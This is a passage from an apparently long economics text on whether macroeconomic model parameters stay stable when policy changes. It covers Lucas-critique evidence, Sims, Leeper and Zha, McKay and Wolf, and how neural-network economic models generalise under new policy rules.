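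Estrella and Fuhrer then measured how much worse each model fitted when its inflation and output equations had to keep the same parameters across a break but its interest-rate rule could change. The table shows the probability that the fit would worsen at least this much by chance if the parameters had really stayed constant.

| Model | 1966–79 and 1979–82 | 1966–79 and 1979–87 | 1966–79 and 1979–97 | All three breaks |
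|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Forward-looking | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| Forward-looking, lasting shocks | 0.049 | 0.044 | 0.0015 | 0.013 |

By the usual 5% standard, the backward-looking model passes every test and both forward-looking models fail every one.

The result for the simple forward-looking model is weaker evidence against it than it first appears. The model predicts that inflation and the output gap will stay very close to their averages, and those averages shifted after 1979. When Estrella and Fuhrer let the constants differ between periods, they could no longer reject stability in the other parameters. The model with lasting shocks also did better when they allowed for the limited sample size, which raised the probability for 1979–97 from 0.0015 to 0.11.

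Estrella and Fuhrer also found a significant change in the backward-looking model in 1983 when they searched for the most likely break date instead of choosing one in advance. The forward-looking models changed most in 1976 and 1978, before Volcker took office. These estimated dates are imprecise, but they suggest that the forward-looking models failed partly because they described the economy badly, regardless of changes in policy.

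Rudebusch's simulations also suggest that the backward-looking model's success is weak evidence of stability, since a test can easily miss changes in such equations. Estrella and Fuhrer have stronger support for their conclusion that deriving an equation from optimal decisions and rational expectations does not guarantee that it will stay constant.

### Why price stickiness depends on inflation

Most DSGE models at central banks used Calvo's assumption that a fixed fraction of firms, chosen at random, can change their prices each quarter. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2008), in *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, examined whether that fraction is fixed. They estimated a model much like Smets and Wouters's on 184 quarters of American data, but allowed selected parameters to drift. People in the model know about this drift and plan accordingly.

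According to their estimates, firms kept prices unchanged for long periods in the late 1950s. The average period shortened quickly in the 1960s as inflation rose, then began to lengthen in the late 1970s and was still lengthening at the end of the century. Wages also became more flexible in the 1970s and stickier again in the early 1980s.

A simple calculation shows why a firm would behave like this. Suppose that changing a price costs F, because the firm has to print new catalogues and talk to its customers. Suppose also that a price g per cent away from its ideal level costs the firm g² a year in lost profit. With inflation of π per cent a year, an unchanged price drifts away from the ideal by π points a year. A firm that changes its price every T years will set it a little too high, so that it ends up equally far below the ideal. Its average yearly cost is

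F / T + π²T² / 12

and the cheapest interval between price changes is

T = (6F / π²)^(1/3)

If F is 4/3, the firm should change its price every two years when inflation is 1% and every six months when inflation is 8%. The fraction of firms changing their prices in a quarter therefore rises from 1/8 to 1/2, although F is the same.

This fraction largely determines κ, the effect of output on inflation in the New Keynesian Phillips curve. When β is close to 1, κ is proportional to the square of the fraction of firms that change their prices, divided by the fraction that do not. Raising the first fraction from 1/8 to 1/2 makes κ 28 times larger. The example exaggerates the effect, since real firms also change prices when their own costs change, even without inflation. But the frequency of price changes depends on both the policy regime and the cost of changing a price, much as bρ combines technology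 with the subsidy rule.

Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez's estimates are weaker evidence than this reasoning. Their sample is short for such a complicated model, and they let only one group of parameters drift at a time. When they studied price stickiness, they held the policy rule fixed, so changes in the Federal Reserve's behaviour may explain some of the apparent change in firms' behaviour. In a separate run, they estimated that the response of interest rates to inflation rose from slightly above 1 in the 1960s to as much as 6 in one quarter of the early 1980s. They acknowledged that their model left out energy prices and kept the typical size of shocks constant, and that either simplification could produce spurious drift.

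Later evidence on individual prices supports the main finding. In 2018 Emi Nakamura, Jón Steinsson and colleagues published American price records going back to 1977, which showed that firms changed prices more often when inflation was high around 1980.

### Price indexation in different monetary regimes

Inflation in the post-war United States was more persistent than Calvo's assumption could explain, so model builders added *indexation*. A firm that cannot reconsider its price this quarter still raises it by a fraction α of last quarter's inflation. With β close to 1, the Phillips curve becomes

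inflation(t) = [1 / (1 + α)] × expected inflation(t+1) + [α / (1 + α)] × inflation(t−1) + κ × output gap(t) + cost shock(t)

If α is 0, past inflation has no direct effect. If α is 1, past and expected inflation matter equally.

The value of α affects how much output is lost when a central bank stops inflation. Suppose inflation is 1% a quarter, κ is 0.1, and everyone believes the central bank's promise to end inflation at once. With α at 0, inflation stops with no loss of output. With α at 0.8, indexation alone would add 0.44 points to inflation in the first quarter, and output would have to be 4.4% below normal to offset this.

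Benati (2008), in *Investigating Inflation Persistence Across Monetary Regimes*, asked whether α stays the same when the monetary regime changes. He focused particularly on *inflation targeting*, in which the authorities announce a numerical goal for inflation. New Zealand, Canada, Britain and Sweden adopted it between 1990 and 1993. The table shows the most likely values of α from an earlier draft of the article, with 90% ranges in brackets for the most recent regime.

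| Country | Post-war decades to 2005 | Recent regime | Gold standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.65 | 0.02 (0.01–0.25) | 0.02 |
| Canada | 0.72 | 0.29 (0.14–0.43) | – |
| Sweden | – | 0.00 (0.00–0.13) | 0.05 |
| New Zealand | – | 0.02 (0.01–0.16) | – |
| United States | 0.83 | 0.51 (0.33–0.76) | 0.09 |

The recent regime is inflation targeting, except in the United States, where it is the period after 1982. The published article reports similarly low values for the euro area under monetary union and for Switzerland.

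Inflation also became less persistent. In Britain, the coefficients on past inflation summed to 0.88 between 1972 and 1992 and to −0.31 under inflation targeting, which is not significantly different from zero. In Canada, the sum fell from 1.00 to 0.34. In the United States after 1982, it was 0.91 for the prices of everything the country produces but 0.41 for consumer prices.

Alogoskoufis and Smith had already shown that inflation persistence varies between regimes. Benati then showed that a parameter economists had added to explain this persistence, and then treated as permanent, varies too. If the Federal Reserve had used a model with α fixed at 0.83 to decide whether to adopt an inflation target, it would probably have overestimated how long inflation would persist under the new regime.

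The estimates may exaggerate how much firms' behaviour changed. Benati's model assumes a constant average inflation rate within each sample, but the post-war samples combine years when people expected 10% inflation with years when they expected 2%. Last quarter's inflation therefore helps show which kind of year it is, so an economist could estimate a high α even if no firm indexed its prices. Benati suspected something similar in the United States, where the Federal Reserve had no announced target until 2012, so people had to infer its goal from events. Whether firms stopped indexing or never indexed, α is not a fixed feature of how they set prices.

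The data also have problems. The inflation-targeting samples cover at most 16 years, and errors in old price records make inflation under the gold standard look less persistent than it was.

### A single household standing for many

Parameters can also move when a model replaces many different people with a single representative household, even if the economist has described every individual decision correctly. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez give the example of an economy with a young and an old generation, where each generation's patience never changes. If an economist fits a model with one household that lives forever, that household's estimated patience will vary with the proportion of young people, so a baby boom will look like a change in preferences.

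*Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and the Lucas Critique* (Chang, Kim and Schorfheide, 2010) studies this problem in a simulated economy. The households have the same tastes but differ in savings and productivity. They cannot insure against a fall in earnings, and they work either a fixed number of hours or none. Each household has a *reservation wage*, the lowest wage at which it will work. The only shocks that affect the whole economy are changes in productivity.

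Total employment therefore depends on how many people have reservation wages close to the current wage. Suppose 60 people out of 100 have jobs, and a 1% rise in wages would persuade another 1.2 to work. Employment would rise by 2%, so a representative household would appear to have a labour supply elasticity of 2. Now suppose the government cuts income tax and employment rises to 70. The people still at home need more persuading, so another 1% rise in wages brings in only 0.7 of them and the elasticity falls to 1. The representative household seems to have become less responsive to wages, although nobody's preferences have changed.

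Technology can appear to change for the same reason. If 60 people produce 10 units each and a tax cut brings in five more who produce 6 each, average output per worker falls from 10 to about 9.7. In a model that treats all workers as identical, this will show up as a 3% decline in technology.

Chang and colleagues simulated an economy with the American taxes and transfers of 1984, then fitted a representative-household model to the simulated totals. The parameter describing a household's willingness to shift work between periods was 0.4 for each simulated household, but the estimate for the representative household was between 2.0 and 2.3. In the fitted model, "preference shocks" accounted for more than a third of the variation in hours worked, although the simulated economy had none.

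Chang and colleagues then repeated the exercise under five other fiscal regimes, including a lower tax on wages, a higher tax on capital and the actual policies of 1960 and 2004. The estimates of productivity, patience and the labour supply elasticity varied considerably. When they used the 1984 estimates to predict the effects of the other policies, the errors from aggregation were much larger than the model's margins of uncertainty.

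An economist looking only at the 1984 data would have had little warning, because the representative-household model fitted them so well that it was favoured over a VAR by odds of about ten billion to one. But we cannot infer from the simulation how large the errors would be in practice, because the simulated economy differs from the American one in important ways. Hours worked vary about three times as much in the actual data, and the same model fitted to those data gives a labour supply elasticity of only 0.34.

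### Good advice from a misspecified model

A model whose parameters move can still lead to sensible policy, as Timothy Cogley and Takeshi Yagihashi showed in a 2010 study. In the draft described by Chang and colleagues, Cogley and Yagihashi simulated an economy in which firms pay a cost to change their prices, under two monetary policies. They then fitted a model to the simulated data, using Calvo's assumption that a fixed fraction of firms change their prices each period. Some of the model's parameters changed with policy, but policies based on it still worked well in the simulated economy.

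A central bank can misjudge how often firms change prices and still choose a good rule, if it should respond firmly to inflation whether they change prices every six months or every twelve. An error in κ matters much more if the bank wants to know how much output it will lose by bringing inflation down.

In 2014 Samuel Hurtado asked whether a DSGE model would have served policymakers better in the 1970s. The evidence above suggests that it would have helped with some decisions and misled them on others. A New Keynesian model implies almost no lasting gain in output from permanent inflation, so it would have given policymakers reason to avoid the worst mistake of the period. But if economists had estimated it on data from the 1950s and early 1960s, they would have concluded that firms rarely change prices and underestimated how quickly inflation would respond to a boom. The parameters would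 also have shifted as inflation rose.

### Structure as a matter of degree

Economists who accept this evidence can try to model the decisions that their parameters summarise. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez recommended looking more closely at *state-dependent pricing*, in which firms decide when to change a price by weighing the cost against the benefit. In the example above, the economist would estimate F and use it to calculate the frequency of price changes at any inflation rate. Such models are harder to solve, because the economist must track how far each firm's price is from its ideal level. F may also change, for instance when a supermarket replaces paper price labels with electronic ones, but there is no obvious reason why a new central bank rule would change it.

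A model that includes different kinds of household can explain why total labour supply responds differently under different taxes. Such a model is harder to solve, because the economy's behaviour depends on the whole distribution of savings and earnings. Chang and colleagues kept their simulation manageable by assuming that households forecast wages and interest rates from a few summary figures, chiefly the total capital stock. Households may change this forecasting method when policy changes. Chang and colleagues also took the distribution of skills as given, but it might respond to a permanent change in taxes if people stayed in education longer.

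Each refinement takes more time and data, and replaces a parameter with one that moves less when policy changes. Economists cannot refine their models indefinitely, so they have to accept some parameters that are stable only over a limited range of policies. *Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and the Policy-(In)variance of DSGE Model Parameters*, a later version of Chang and colleagues' study, acknowledges that modelling people's differences explicitly is not always feasible, and advises users of highly aggregated models to remember that the parameters may change with policy.

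In the pricing example, raising inflation from 2% to 2.5% shortens the best interval between price changes from about 15 months to 13, so a central bank considering that change could reasonably treat the frequency as fixed. It could not do so if inflation were going to rise to 8%, which would shorten the interval to six months. Evidence from years of low inflation may not reveal this limit. Peter Klenow and Oleksiy Kryvtsov found that changes in the average size of price adjustments explained 95% of the monthly variation in American inflation between 1988 and 2003, while changes in their frequency explained very little. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez replied that inflation had been too low in those years to show how much the frequency can change.

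A parameter can therefore be more or less structural, just as Haavelmo thought a relation could be more or less autonomous. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez, citing Hurwicz, warned economists that calling something structural does not make it theoretically superior. Estrella and Fuhrer concluded that economists should test all models for stability before using them to evaluate policy, even those derived from optimal decisions.

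## Policy analysis without a full structural model, 1980–2026

A full structural model takes years to build, and its supposedly deep parameters may still change when policy does. Christopher Sims argued from the early 1980s that most policy advice does not need such a model. In his view, governments rarely change their rules permanently, and economists can predict the effects of ordinary decisions from those of similar past decisions.

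### Sims on ordinary policy decisions

Sims criticized the large forecasting models in *Macroeconomics and Reality* (1980). Their builders had distinguished the equations from one another by assuming that certain variables affect one kind of decision and not another. Sims argued that they chose these assumptions because doing so simplified the equations without contradicting the data, not because anyone knew the assumptions to be true. He preferred vector autoregressions (VARs), which need few such assumptions.

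As Sims recalled in *Monetary Policy Models*, many economists concluded from Lucas's paper that economics could not help with a central bank's month-to-month decisions and should study only the choice of a policy rule.

In *Policy Analysis with Econometric Models*, Sims (1982) replied that permanent changes of rule are rare by definition, since a rule that changes often was never permanent. Politicians often promise a permanent change, but the public knows that their opponents may soon return to power. Suppose one party wants the money supply to grow by 2% a year and the other by 8%, and actual growth is an average weighted by each party's influence. If the first party has three-quarters of the influence, money grows by 3.5%. As influence shifts over time, the historical record covers most of the range from 2% to 8%, including the reactions of people who knew that policy might shift again.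 An economist can then estimate the effect of moving from 3.5% to 5% directly from that record. If one party had been in charge throughout, she would need a theory of expectations to predict what would happen under the other.

Sims accepted that policy works partly through expectations, but he denied that economists must therefore model how people form them. He compared the problem to predicting the effect of a tax on peanuts. Suppose buyers want 100 − 2p sacks at a price of p, and growers who pay a tax of t on each sack supply 10 + 3(p − t). The market balances when

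p = 18 + 0.6t

The 0.6 depends on how both buyers and growers respond to price. But if the tax has varied in the past for reasons unrelated to the peanut market, an economist can find the 0.6 by comparing prices with taxes, without learning the 2 or the 3. Marschak's monopolist was in a similar position as long as his tax stayed the same. If there has never been a peanut tax, the economist has to estimate supply and demand separately, which requires stronger assumptions.

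Kydland and Prescott had described how reasoning of this kind could lead a government into ever higher inflation. In their account, economists find that inflation lowers unemployment, so the government raises inflation. The curve shifts, and the economists re-estimate it and recommend a further increase. Sims answered that this could continue only if the economists ignored the data their own advice produced. If they tried adding past inflation to their equation, they would soon find that unemployment depends on how far inflation is above its recent average. American experience partly supports him, because the estimated sums of the coefficients on past inflation rose towards one in the 1970s. But economists learned this only after years of high inflation, some of which a better theory could have prevented.

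Sims called the critique "a cautionary footnote" to policy analysis, a special case of the warning that statistical models become unreliable far outside the conditions in which economists estimated them. But he credited rational expectations with showing that a policy can be unusual in its pattern as well as its size. Suppose a policy variable normally changes by about 3% a quarter, up or down at random. A rise of 25% in one quarter is obviously unprecedented. Each of twelve successive 3% rises looks ordinary, but they add up to 36%, compared with a typical total change over twelve quarters of 3 × √12, or about 10%. People who saw this happen would start to forecast differently.

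He also questioned whether it is safe to assume that the public understands the government's plans. In a game where one player's loss is the other's gain, it is safe to assume that your opponent knows your strategy, because you can only do better if your opponent doesn't. But a government does not gain when its citizens lose, so a policy designed for a well-informed public may turn out much worse than predicted if the public is confused.

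Sims saw a harder problem in separating what policymakers do from what they respond to. If a central bank raises its interest rate whenever it foresees inflation, high interest rates will tend to precede high inflation. A careless reader of the data will conclude that high rates cause inflation, the same mistake as taking the habit of Haavelmo's bankers for a causal law. In *Are forecasting models usable for policy analysis?*, Sims argued that every model used for decisions needs some uncertain assumptions to deal with this problem. He thought an advantage of the assumptions in a VAR was that economists could measure how uncertain they were.

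Sims's case is strongest for decisions that a central bank makes several times a year. It is weak for events such as the opening of the Federal Reserve in 1914, whose effects no earlier American data could have shown. He advised treating radically new policies with suspicion because nobody can know their effects. That advice is sensible but of little help to a government whose existing policy is failing.

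### Regimes that people expect to end

Lucas's calculations compare an economy where everyone expects the old rule to last for ever with one where everyone expects the same of the new rule. Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon pointed out in a 1982 paper, and again in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: Note* (1984), that this is inconsistent. If a government can choose a new rule, rational people under the old rule would not have thought a change impossible. Leeper and Zha explain in *Modest policy interventions* (2003) that Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon proposed treating anything that changes unpredictably, including the policy rule, as random. People then assign probabilities to all the possible rules, and they always allow for a return to an earlier one.

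The subsidy example shows how this affects a prediction. Suppose b is 1 and the government's rule has ρ equal to either 0.9 or 0.2. Firms can see which rule is in force, and they know there is a 10% chance each year that the government will switch to the other. Under the more persistent rule, they forecast next year's subsidy as

(0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.83

times this year's, so the slope of their orders is 0.83. Under the other rule, the slope is 0.27.

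An economist who thinks both rules are permanent will divide 0.83 by 0.9, conclude that b is 0.92, and predict a slope of 0.92 × 0.2 = 0.18 after the switch, which is a third too low. She accounts for the change in ρ, as Lucas recommended, but makes a similar mistake about what firms expected. A colleague with data from several earlier switches could estimate both slopes from those data without any theory.

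If policy is a random draw from known possibilities, as this approach assumes, it is unclear what an economist is doing when she advises a government to choose one of them. In his 2011 Nobel lecture, Sims said a major weakness of the tradition that began with Haavelmo was its failure to address how policy can be both random and chosen. His answer in 1982 was that each official may have definite reasons for a decision, but the public cannot predict whose view will prevail. An official can therefore use advice to make a real choice that still looks partly random to the public.

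The odds of a switch can also change. If a new law made it much harder for the government to return to the old rule, the 10% would fall and both slopes would change. Treating policy as random makes more policies count as ordinary, but not all of them.

### Leeper and Zha's measure of modesty

Applying Sims's argument requires a way to tell whether a proposed policy is ordinary. Eric Leeper and Tao Zha developed a test for central banks. They defined a *modest policy intervention* as a policy action too small to make people conclude that the rule has changed.

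They described policies in terms of policy surprises. A *policy surprise* is a measured change in current or expected future policy that people did not anticipate and that was not a response to the economy. Some surprises occur in any period, because central bankers disagree and change their minds. Leeper and Zha calculate the series of surprises that a proposed policy would require, and use a VAR to predict their combined effect. They then compute

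modesty statistic = predicted effect ÷ standard deviation of the effect of ordinary surprises over the same period

If the result has an absolute value near or above 2, people would rarely have seen anything like it under the existing rule, so the VAR's prediction may be unreliable.

Suppose a surprise of typical size permanently changes the price level by 0.2%. Over 16 quarters, ordinary surprises partly cancel, so the standard deviation of their combined effect is 0.2 × √16 = 0.8%. A single surprise of twice the typical size moves prices by 0.4%, half that standard deviation, so the statistic is 0.5. If the central bank delivers surprises of only two-thirds the typical size, but in the same direction every quarter, prices move by 2.1%. The statistic is then 2.7, so this policy is not modest, even though no single surprise would stand out.

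To test the measure, Leeper and Zha simulated an economy that switches at random between slow money growth, about 3% a year, and fast, about 13%. People cannot observe which regime they are in and have to infer it from money growth. At the start, they are 98% sure that they are in the slow regime. The table shows the effects on output after four years, measured in standard deviations of the effect of ordinary surprises. A VAR captures the direct effect but misses the effect of changed beliefs.

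| Monetary expansion | Direct effect (modesty statistic) | Effect of changed beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of a typical surprise, every month for four years | 3.45 | −3.50 |
| One-third of a typical surprise, every month for four years | 1.61 | −0.63 |
| Eight times a typical surprise, for four months only | 0.22 | −0.17 |
| As in the first row, but with more similar regimes | 3.32 | −0.06 |

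In the first row, people become 96% sure that the fast regime has begun. The VAR predicts a boom, but the change in beliefs cancels almost all of it, much as Friedman had predicted for permanent inflation. The enormous expansion in the third row also convinces people that the regime has changed, but only for a few months, until the expansion stops. After four years, neither the expansion nor the change in beliefs has much effect on output. A central bank that cared about the first few months would still be unwise to rely on the VAR.

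The last row shows a false alarm. Leeper and Zha based its two regimes on American data, with average money growth of 6.4% and 9.4%. These rates are so similar that people continue to believe they are in the slow regime, and the VAR's prediction is accurate despite a statistic of 3.32. The statistic can also miss a real problem when people are already unsure which regime they are in, because a small surprise may be enough to change their beliefs.

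Leeper and Zha applied the method to the Federal Reserve with a six-variable monthly VAR covering 1959–98. To identify policy surprises, they assumed that output, consumer prices and unemployment do not respond to monetary policy within the month, and that the Federal Reserve sets policy before it knows that month's figures for them. They found that surprises had qualitatively similar effects in different parts of the sample, though a change can easily go undetected in such comparisons.

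In September 1990 the Federal Reserve's interest rate was 8.2%. Holding it there for four years would have produced a modesty statistic of −7.1 for output. The Federal Reserve normally cuts its rate when the economy weakens, so keeping it constant would have required ever larger surprises. Raising the rate by about three-quarters of a point over the next four months would have been modest, with no statistic larger than 1.5. Compared with the path the Federal Reserve actually chose, this increase would still have raised the estimated probability of a recession in 1991 from 27% to 53%, and the probability that inflation would stay below 5.5% in both 1992 and 1993 from 36% to 57%.

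These examples support Sims's claim that ordinary decisions can have large effects without altering how people form expectations. But the comparison depends on measuring past surprises accurately. If an economist estimates a single policy rule for a period that included a change of regime, she will count some of that change as surprises. Ordinary surprises will then look larger than they were, and a drastic new policy may seem modest.

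### McKay and Wolf: imitating a new rule

Leeper and Zha's method does not apply when a central bank is considering a new rule. Sims and Zha had suggested a way to analyse such a change in 1995, and Ben Bernanke, Mark Gertler and Mark Watson used it in 1997 to estimate how oil shocks would have affected the United States if the Federal Reserve had not responded to them. Their calculation adds a new policy surprise in every period, just large enough to make the interest rate follow the alternative rule. It assumes that people never learn that the rule has changed, so in every period they wrongly expect the old rule to return.

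In *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us about Policy Counterfactuals?* (2023), McKay and Wolf found a way to avoid the Lucas critique, provided that economists have measured several kinds of policy surprise.

1. Suppose that households and firms care about the central bank's rule only because it tells them what interest rates to expect.
2. Then they will behave in the same way if they expect the same interest rates for another reason, such as a set of surprises under the old rule.
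3. Some surprises change the interest rate today, and others are announcements about later rates. By combining them, an economist can construct the path of interest rates that the new rule would produce.
4. All these surprises happen today, so people know the whole path from the start. Adding up their measured effects shows what would happen under the new rule.

In an example economy that lasts two years, an oil shock raises inflation. The central bank's old rule sets the interest rate equal to inflation, with both measured from their normal levels. The bank wants to know what would have happened if it had set the rate at twice inflation. An economist has measured the effects of the oil shock and of two kinds of surprise, all under the old rule.

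| Effect, in percentage points | Interest rate, year 1 | Interest rate, year 2 | Inflation, year 1 | Inflation, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil shock | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Surprise A: higher rate now | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Surprise B: higher rate announced for year 2 | −0.4 | 1 | −0.4 | −0.5 |

Surprise B lowers inflation in the first year because firms look ahead when they set prices. The central bank is still following its old rule that year, so it cuts the rate by the same 0.4 points.

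Let a and b be the amounts of the two surprises. The new rule must hold in both years:

4 + a − 0.4b = 2 × (4 − 0.5a − 0.4b)

2 + b = 2 × (2 − 0.5b)

The second equation gives b = 1, and the first then gives a = 1.8. Adding 1.8 times surprise A and one times surprise B to the effects of the oil shock gives interest rates of 5.4% and 3%, and inflation of 2.7% and 1.5%. The interest rate is twice inflation in each year, as the new rule requires.

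The economist never sees the equations that generated the numbers, but we can use them to check this answer. In the first year, inflation is 7.2 minus 0.5 times the current interest rate, minus 0.6 times the rate people expect next year. In the second year, it is 3 minus 0.5 times the current rate. Solving these equations with the new rule also gives inflation of 2.7% and 1.5%, so the economist found the right answer without knowing the 0.6, which describes how much people care about the future.

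The older method uses surprise A in the first year and a new surprise of the same kind in the second. Its figure for first-year inflation, 3%, is too high because people in that calculation expect an interest rate of 2 in the second year. The new rule will produce a rate of 3, and expecting that higher rate would do more to hold prices down.

With more years and more variables, the two equations become a system. Let x be the paths of inflation and output after a shock under the old rule, and z the path of the interest rate. Let Θx and Θz be tables of the measured effects of each kind of surprise on them, and let ν be the list of amounts. If the new rule requires Ax + Bz = 0, the economist looks for the ν that satisfies

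A(x + Θx ν) + B(z + Θz ν) = 0

In the example, A is −2 and B is 1. Inflation and output under the new rule are then x + Θx ν. McKay and Wolf prove that this works in any linear model where the rule affects people only through the expected path of the policy instrument. These include Smets and Wouters's model and many newer models in which households differ in income and wealth. The economist does not have to decide which of these models is right, or even know the old rule.

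McKay and Wolf's method therefore still depends on theory, but on much less of it than Smets and Wouters's model, which requires an economist to trust every equation. An economist using McKay and Wolf's method has to trust only the estimated effects of past surprises and a general assumption about how policy affects people.

### Where the imitation breaks down

The most practical difficulty is that economists have measured too few kinds of surprise. To imitate every possible rule over 40 quarters, they would need 40 kinds, each with a different effect on expected interest rates. With only surprise A in the example, they could make the new rule hold in the first year, but in the second year the interest rate would stay at 2 instead of the required 4.

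McKay and Wolf used two kinds of monetary policy shock. Christina and David Romer identified changes in the Federal Reserve's interest rate that its own forecasts did not explain, and these mostly faded quickly. Mark Gertler and Peter Karadi used movements in financial markets around policy announcements, which reflected more gradual changes. McKay and Wolf chose the combination of the two that came closest to satisfying each new policy rule, and reported how far it was from satisfying the rule exactly.

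They studied a shock to the technology for producing investment goods. Two monetary policy surprises were enough to imitate a target for nominal GDP very accurately, and a rule like Taylor's fairly well except a couple of quarters after the shock. The surprises could not imitate a fixed interest rate, because the rate still fell considerably in the closest version. The combination that best stabilised output and average inflation differed little from what the Federal Reserve had done. This does not show that the Fed's policy was close to ideal, because a better one may have required a path of interest rates that the two surprises could not produce. The shock was also fairly short-lived. Studying a more persistent one would require evidence on announcements about interest rates many years ahead, and such evidence is scarce.

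More data would not help if the policy rule also changes how people interpret the central bank's actions. When a central bank knows more than the public, people may take a rise in the interest rate as a sign that inflation is worse than they thought. How much they infer depends on the rule, just as the way Lucas's sellers interpreted a high price depended on how erratic policy had been. The same path of interest rates can then have different effects under two rules, so the first of the four steps fails.

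The method also requires effects to be proportional to the size of a surprise and independent of the state of the economy. Firms change prices more often when inflation is high, so effects measured at 2% inflation are a poor guide to effects at 8%. McKay and Wolf recommend the method for comparing how central banks might respond to temporary shocks, but not for studying changes in the inflation target. The method therefore cannot settle the original dispute about permanent inflation.

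Finally, the calculation assumes that people understand and believe the new rule from the first day, but investors doubted the Federal Reserve for years after 1979. If people keep expecting the old rule to return, the older method may be more accurate, and inflation in the first year of the example would be nearer 3% than 2.7%. Comparing the two results shows how much the outcome depends on whether people believe the new rule will last.

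### Single decisions and uncertain estimates

According to McKay and Wolf, Régis Barnichon and Geert Mesters used measured surprises more narrowly in their 2021 work, to test whether a particular policy decision was the best available and to look for ways to improve it.

Suppose a central bank forecasts that inflation will be 1 point above its target and output 2% below normal, and that it dislikes both kinds of deviation equally. It measures its loss by the sum of their squares, which is 1 + 4 = 5. Past surprises show that cutting the interest rate by one point raises output by 1% and inflation by 0.5 points. After a cut of c points, the loss would be

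(1 + 0.5c)² + (−2 + c)²

which is smallest when c is 1.2. The loss is then 3.2, so the original decision was not the best one. The calculation requires a forecast, the effects of one kind of surprise and a statement of what the central bank wants. It does not require a model of how people form expectations.

This test needs weaker assumptions than McKay and Wolf's method because it concerns one decision, not a new rule. But a central bank that made the same correction at every meeting would in effect be following a new rule, and people would come to expect the correction. In a 2023 paper, Barnichon and Mesters used assumptions as strong as McKay and Wolf's for their main case and treated more general ones as an extension.

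Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, compare policies that work through a new surprise each quarter with policies that a central bank announces in advance. They acknowledge that the Lucas critique still applies to policies based on surprises when the surprises are large or continue for long, because people will eventually notice that they all go in the same direction.

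Kitagawa and Martinalli consider a central bank at the beginning of 2006 that wants to stabilise output and inflation by choosing a path for its interest rate over eight quarters. With a new surprise each quarter, the recommended policy is much tighter than the Federal Reserve's actual policy was. It requires large surprises for several quarters in a row, which they concede makes it harder to believe that people would be surprised each time.

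Announcing the path avoids this problem if people believe the announcement, but the estimates are still uncertain. Economists usually calculate the best policy as though the estimated effects of surprises were exactly right. Kitagawa and Martinalli compare this with a method that averages over the plausible values. In simulations, they measured how far each method fell short of a policymaker who knew the true effects. The usual method's typical shortfall was almost eight times as large as the averaging method's for repeated surprises, and three times as large for announcements. For 2006, using three kinds of measured surprise, the policy recommended under the averaging method was to announce a moderate rise in interest rates followed by cuts. The usual method produced a path for announcements that differed in shape and direction from its path for repeated surprises.

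## Learned economic models under a changed policy, 2020–2026

Economists have measured only a few kinds of policy surprise, which limits how many new rules they can study from past data. Researchers have tried to study more rules with artificial intelligence. Some have trained neural networks to forecast a whole economy, and others have simulated economies in which AI agents make their own decisions. Both kinds of model can represent much more complicated behaviour than the forecasting equations that Lucas criticised. But they can predict the effects of a new policy only if behaviour in the model responds to the policy rule as people's behaviour would.

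### Learning from a single regime

A neural network is a flexible formula with many numbers that training adjusts until its predictions are close to the data. Suppose an analyst trains one to predict firms' orders from the current subsidy, using years when ρ was 0.9. Orders equalled 0.9 times the subsidy in those years, so the best possible network computes 0.9x. The analyst would normally check it on years held back from training. If those years come from the same regime, the network will predict them perfectly because it has learned the reduced-form slope bρ. Neither the training nor the check requires it to separate b from ρ.

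A flexible formula can also be unreliable outside the range of its training data, a problem a straight line mostly avoids. If the subsidy always stayed between −5 and 5 during training, many formulas will match 0.9x closely in that range but give very different values at 20. A new policy can therefore make the network fail in two ways. Lucas was concerned with the first, in which the policy changes the relation itself, as when the slope falls from 0.9 to 0.2. In the second, the policy moves the economy into unfamiliar states, where the network's predictions are arbitrary even if the relation has not changed.

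A *world model* predicts the next state of an environment from its present state and the action taken. An AI system can use one to compare actions before choosing, and some proposed safety guarantees for AI systems depend on one. The critique still applies to a world model that takes the policy action as an input, because the action does not identify the rule that produced it. If the subsidy is 10, a world model trained in the first regime predicts orders of 9, whichever rule produced that subsidy. Adding data from other regimes helps only if the network's inputs indicate which rule is in force. If half the training years have a ρ of 0.9 and half have 0.2, and the network's only input is the current subsidy, the best single slope is about 0.78, which is wrong under both rules.

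Many decisions require only accurate predictions. *Predictive economics* (Pereira, 2025) defends accurate prediction as a scientific aim in its own right, with examples such as detecting likely tax evasion. Pereira accepts that models without economic structure may fail when policy changes, especially if people adapt strategically. He also notes that machine-learning forecasts adapted quickly to the pandemic because their users could retrain them. Forecasters in the 1970s also re-estimated their equations as conditions changed, but this did not help them predict the effects of a permanent change in a policy rule.

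### Changing the rule in eight simulated economies

*DSGE as a Structured World Model* (Xu, 2026) introduces DSGE-Gym, a benchmark that measures how much accuracy learned models lose when policy changes. History contains few clean changes in policy rules, so Xu generated data from DSGE models, where a researcher can change the rule and calculate what would happen.

Xu trained five kinds of predictor on 5,000 simulated quarters under one policy: a linear regression, a small neural network, and three larger networks that took the last eight quarters as input. The larger networks were an LSTM, which carries a running memory; a transformer, the design behind today's language models; and NextLat, a transformer that also learns to predict its own next internal state. Each predictor had to predict every variable in the next quarter from the current values and the next quarter's shocks. Because the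 predictors are given the shocks, the task tests whether they have learned how the economy works, not how well they forecast.

Xu measured errors in standard deviations of the training data. On new data from the familiar regime, the errors were between about 0.004 and 0.08. When Xu made the shocks five times as large without changing policy, the three larger networks' errors rose to between 3.1 and 4.4, while the linear regression's stayed below 2 in every economy. Xu calls this a collapse, which is a little strong, because shocks that large move the variables roughly five times as far as usual, and a network with an error of 3.5 therefore still accounts for about half of the variation.

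Xu then changed the policy rule. In the table, "one rule" means that a predictor trained only on the original policy, and "several rules" means that it also trained on simulated data from other policies.

| Economy (number of variables) | Change of policy | Transformer's error: one rule / several rules | Linear regression's error: one rule / several rules |
|---|---|---|---|
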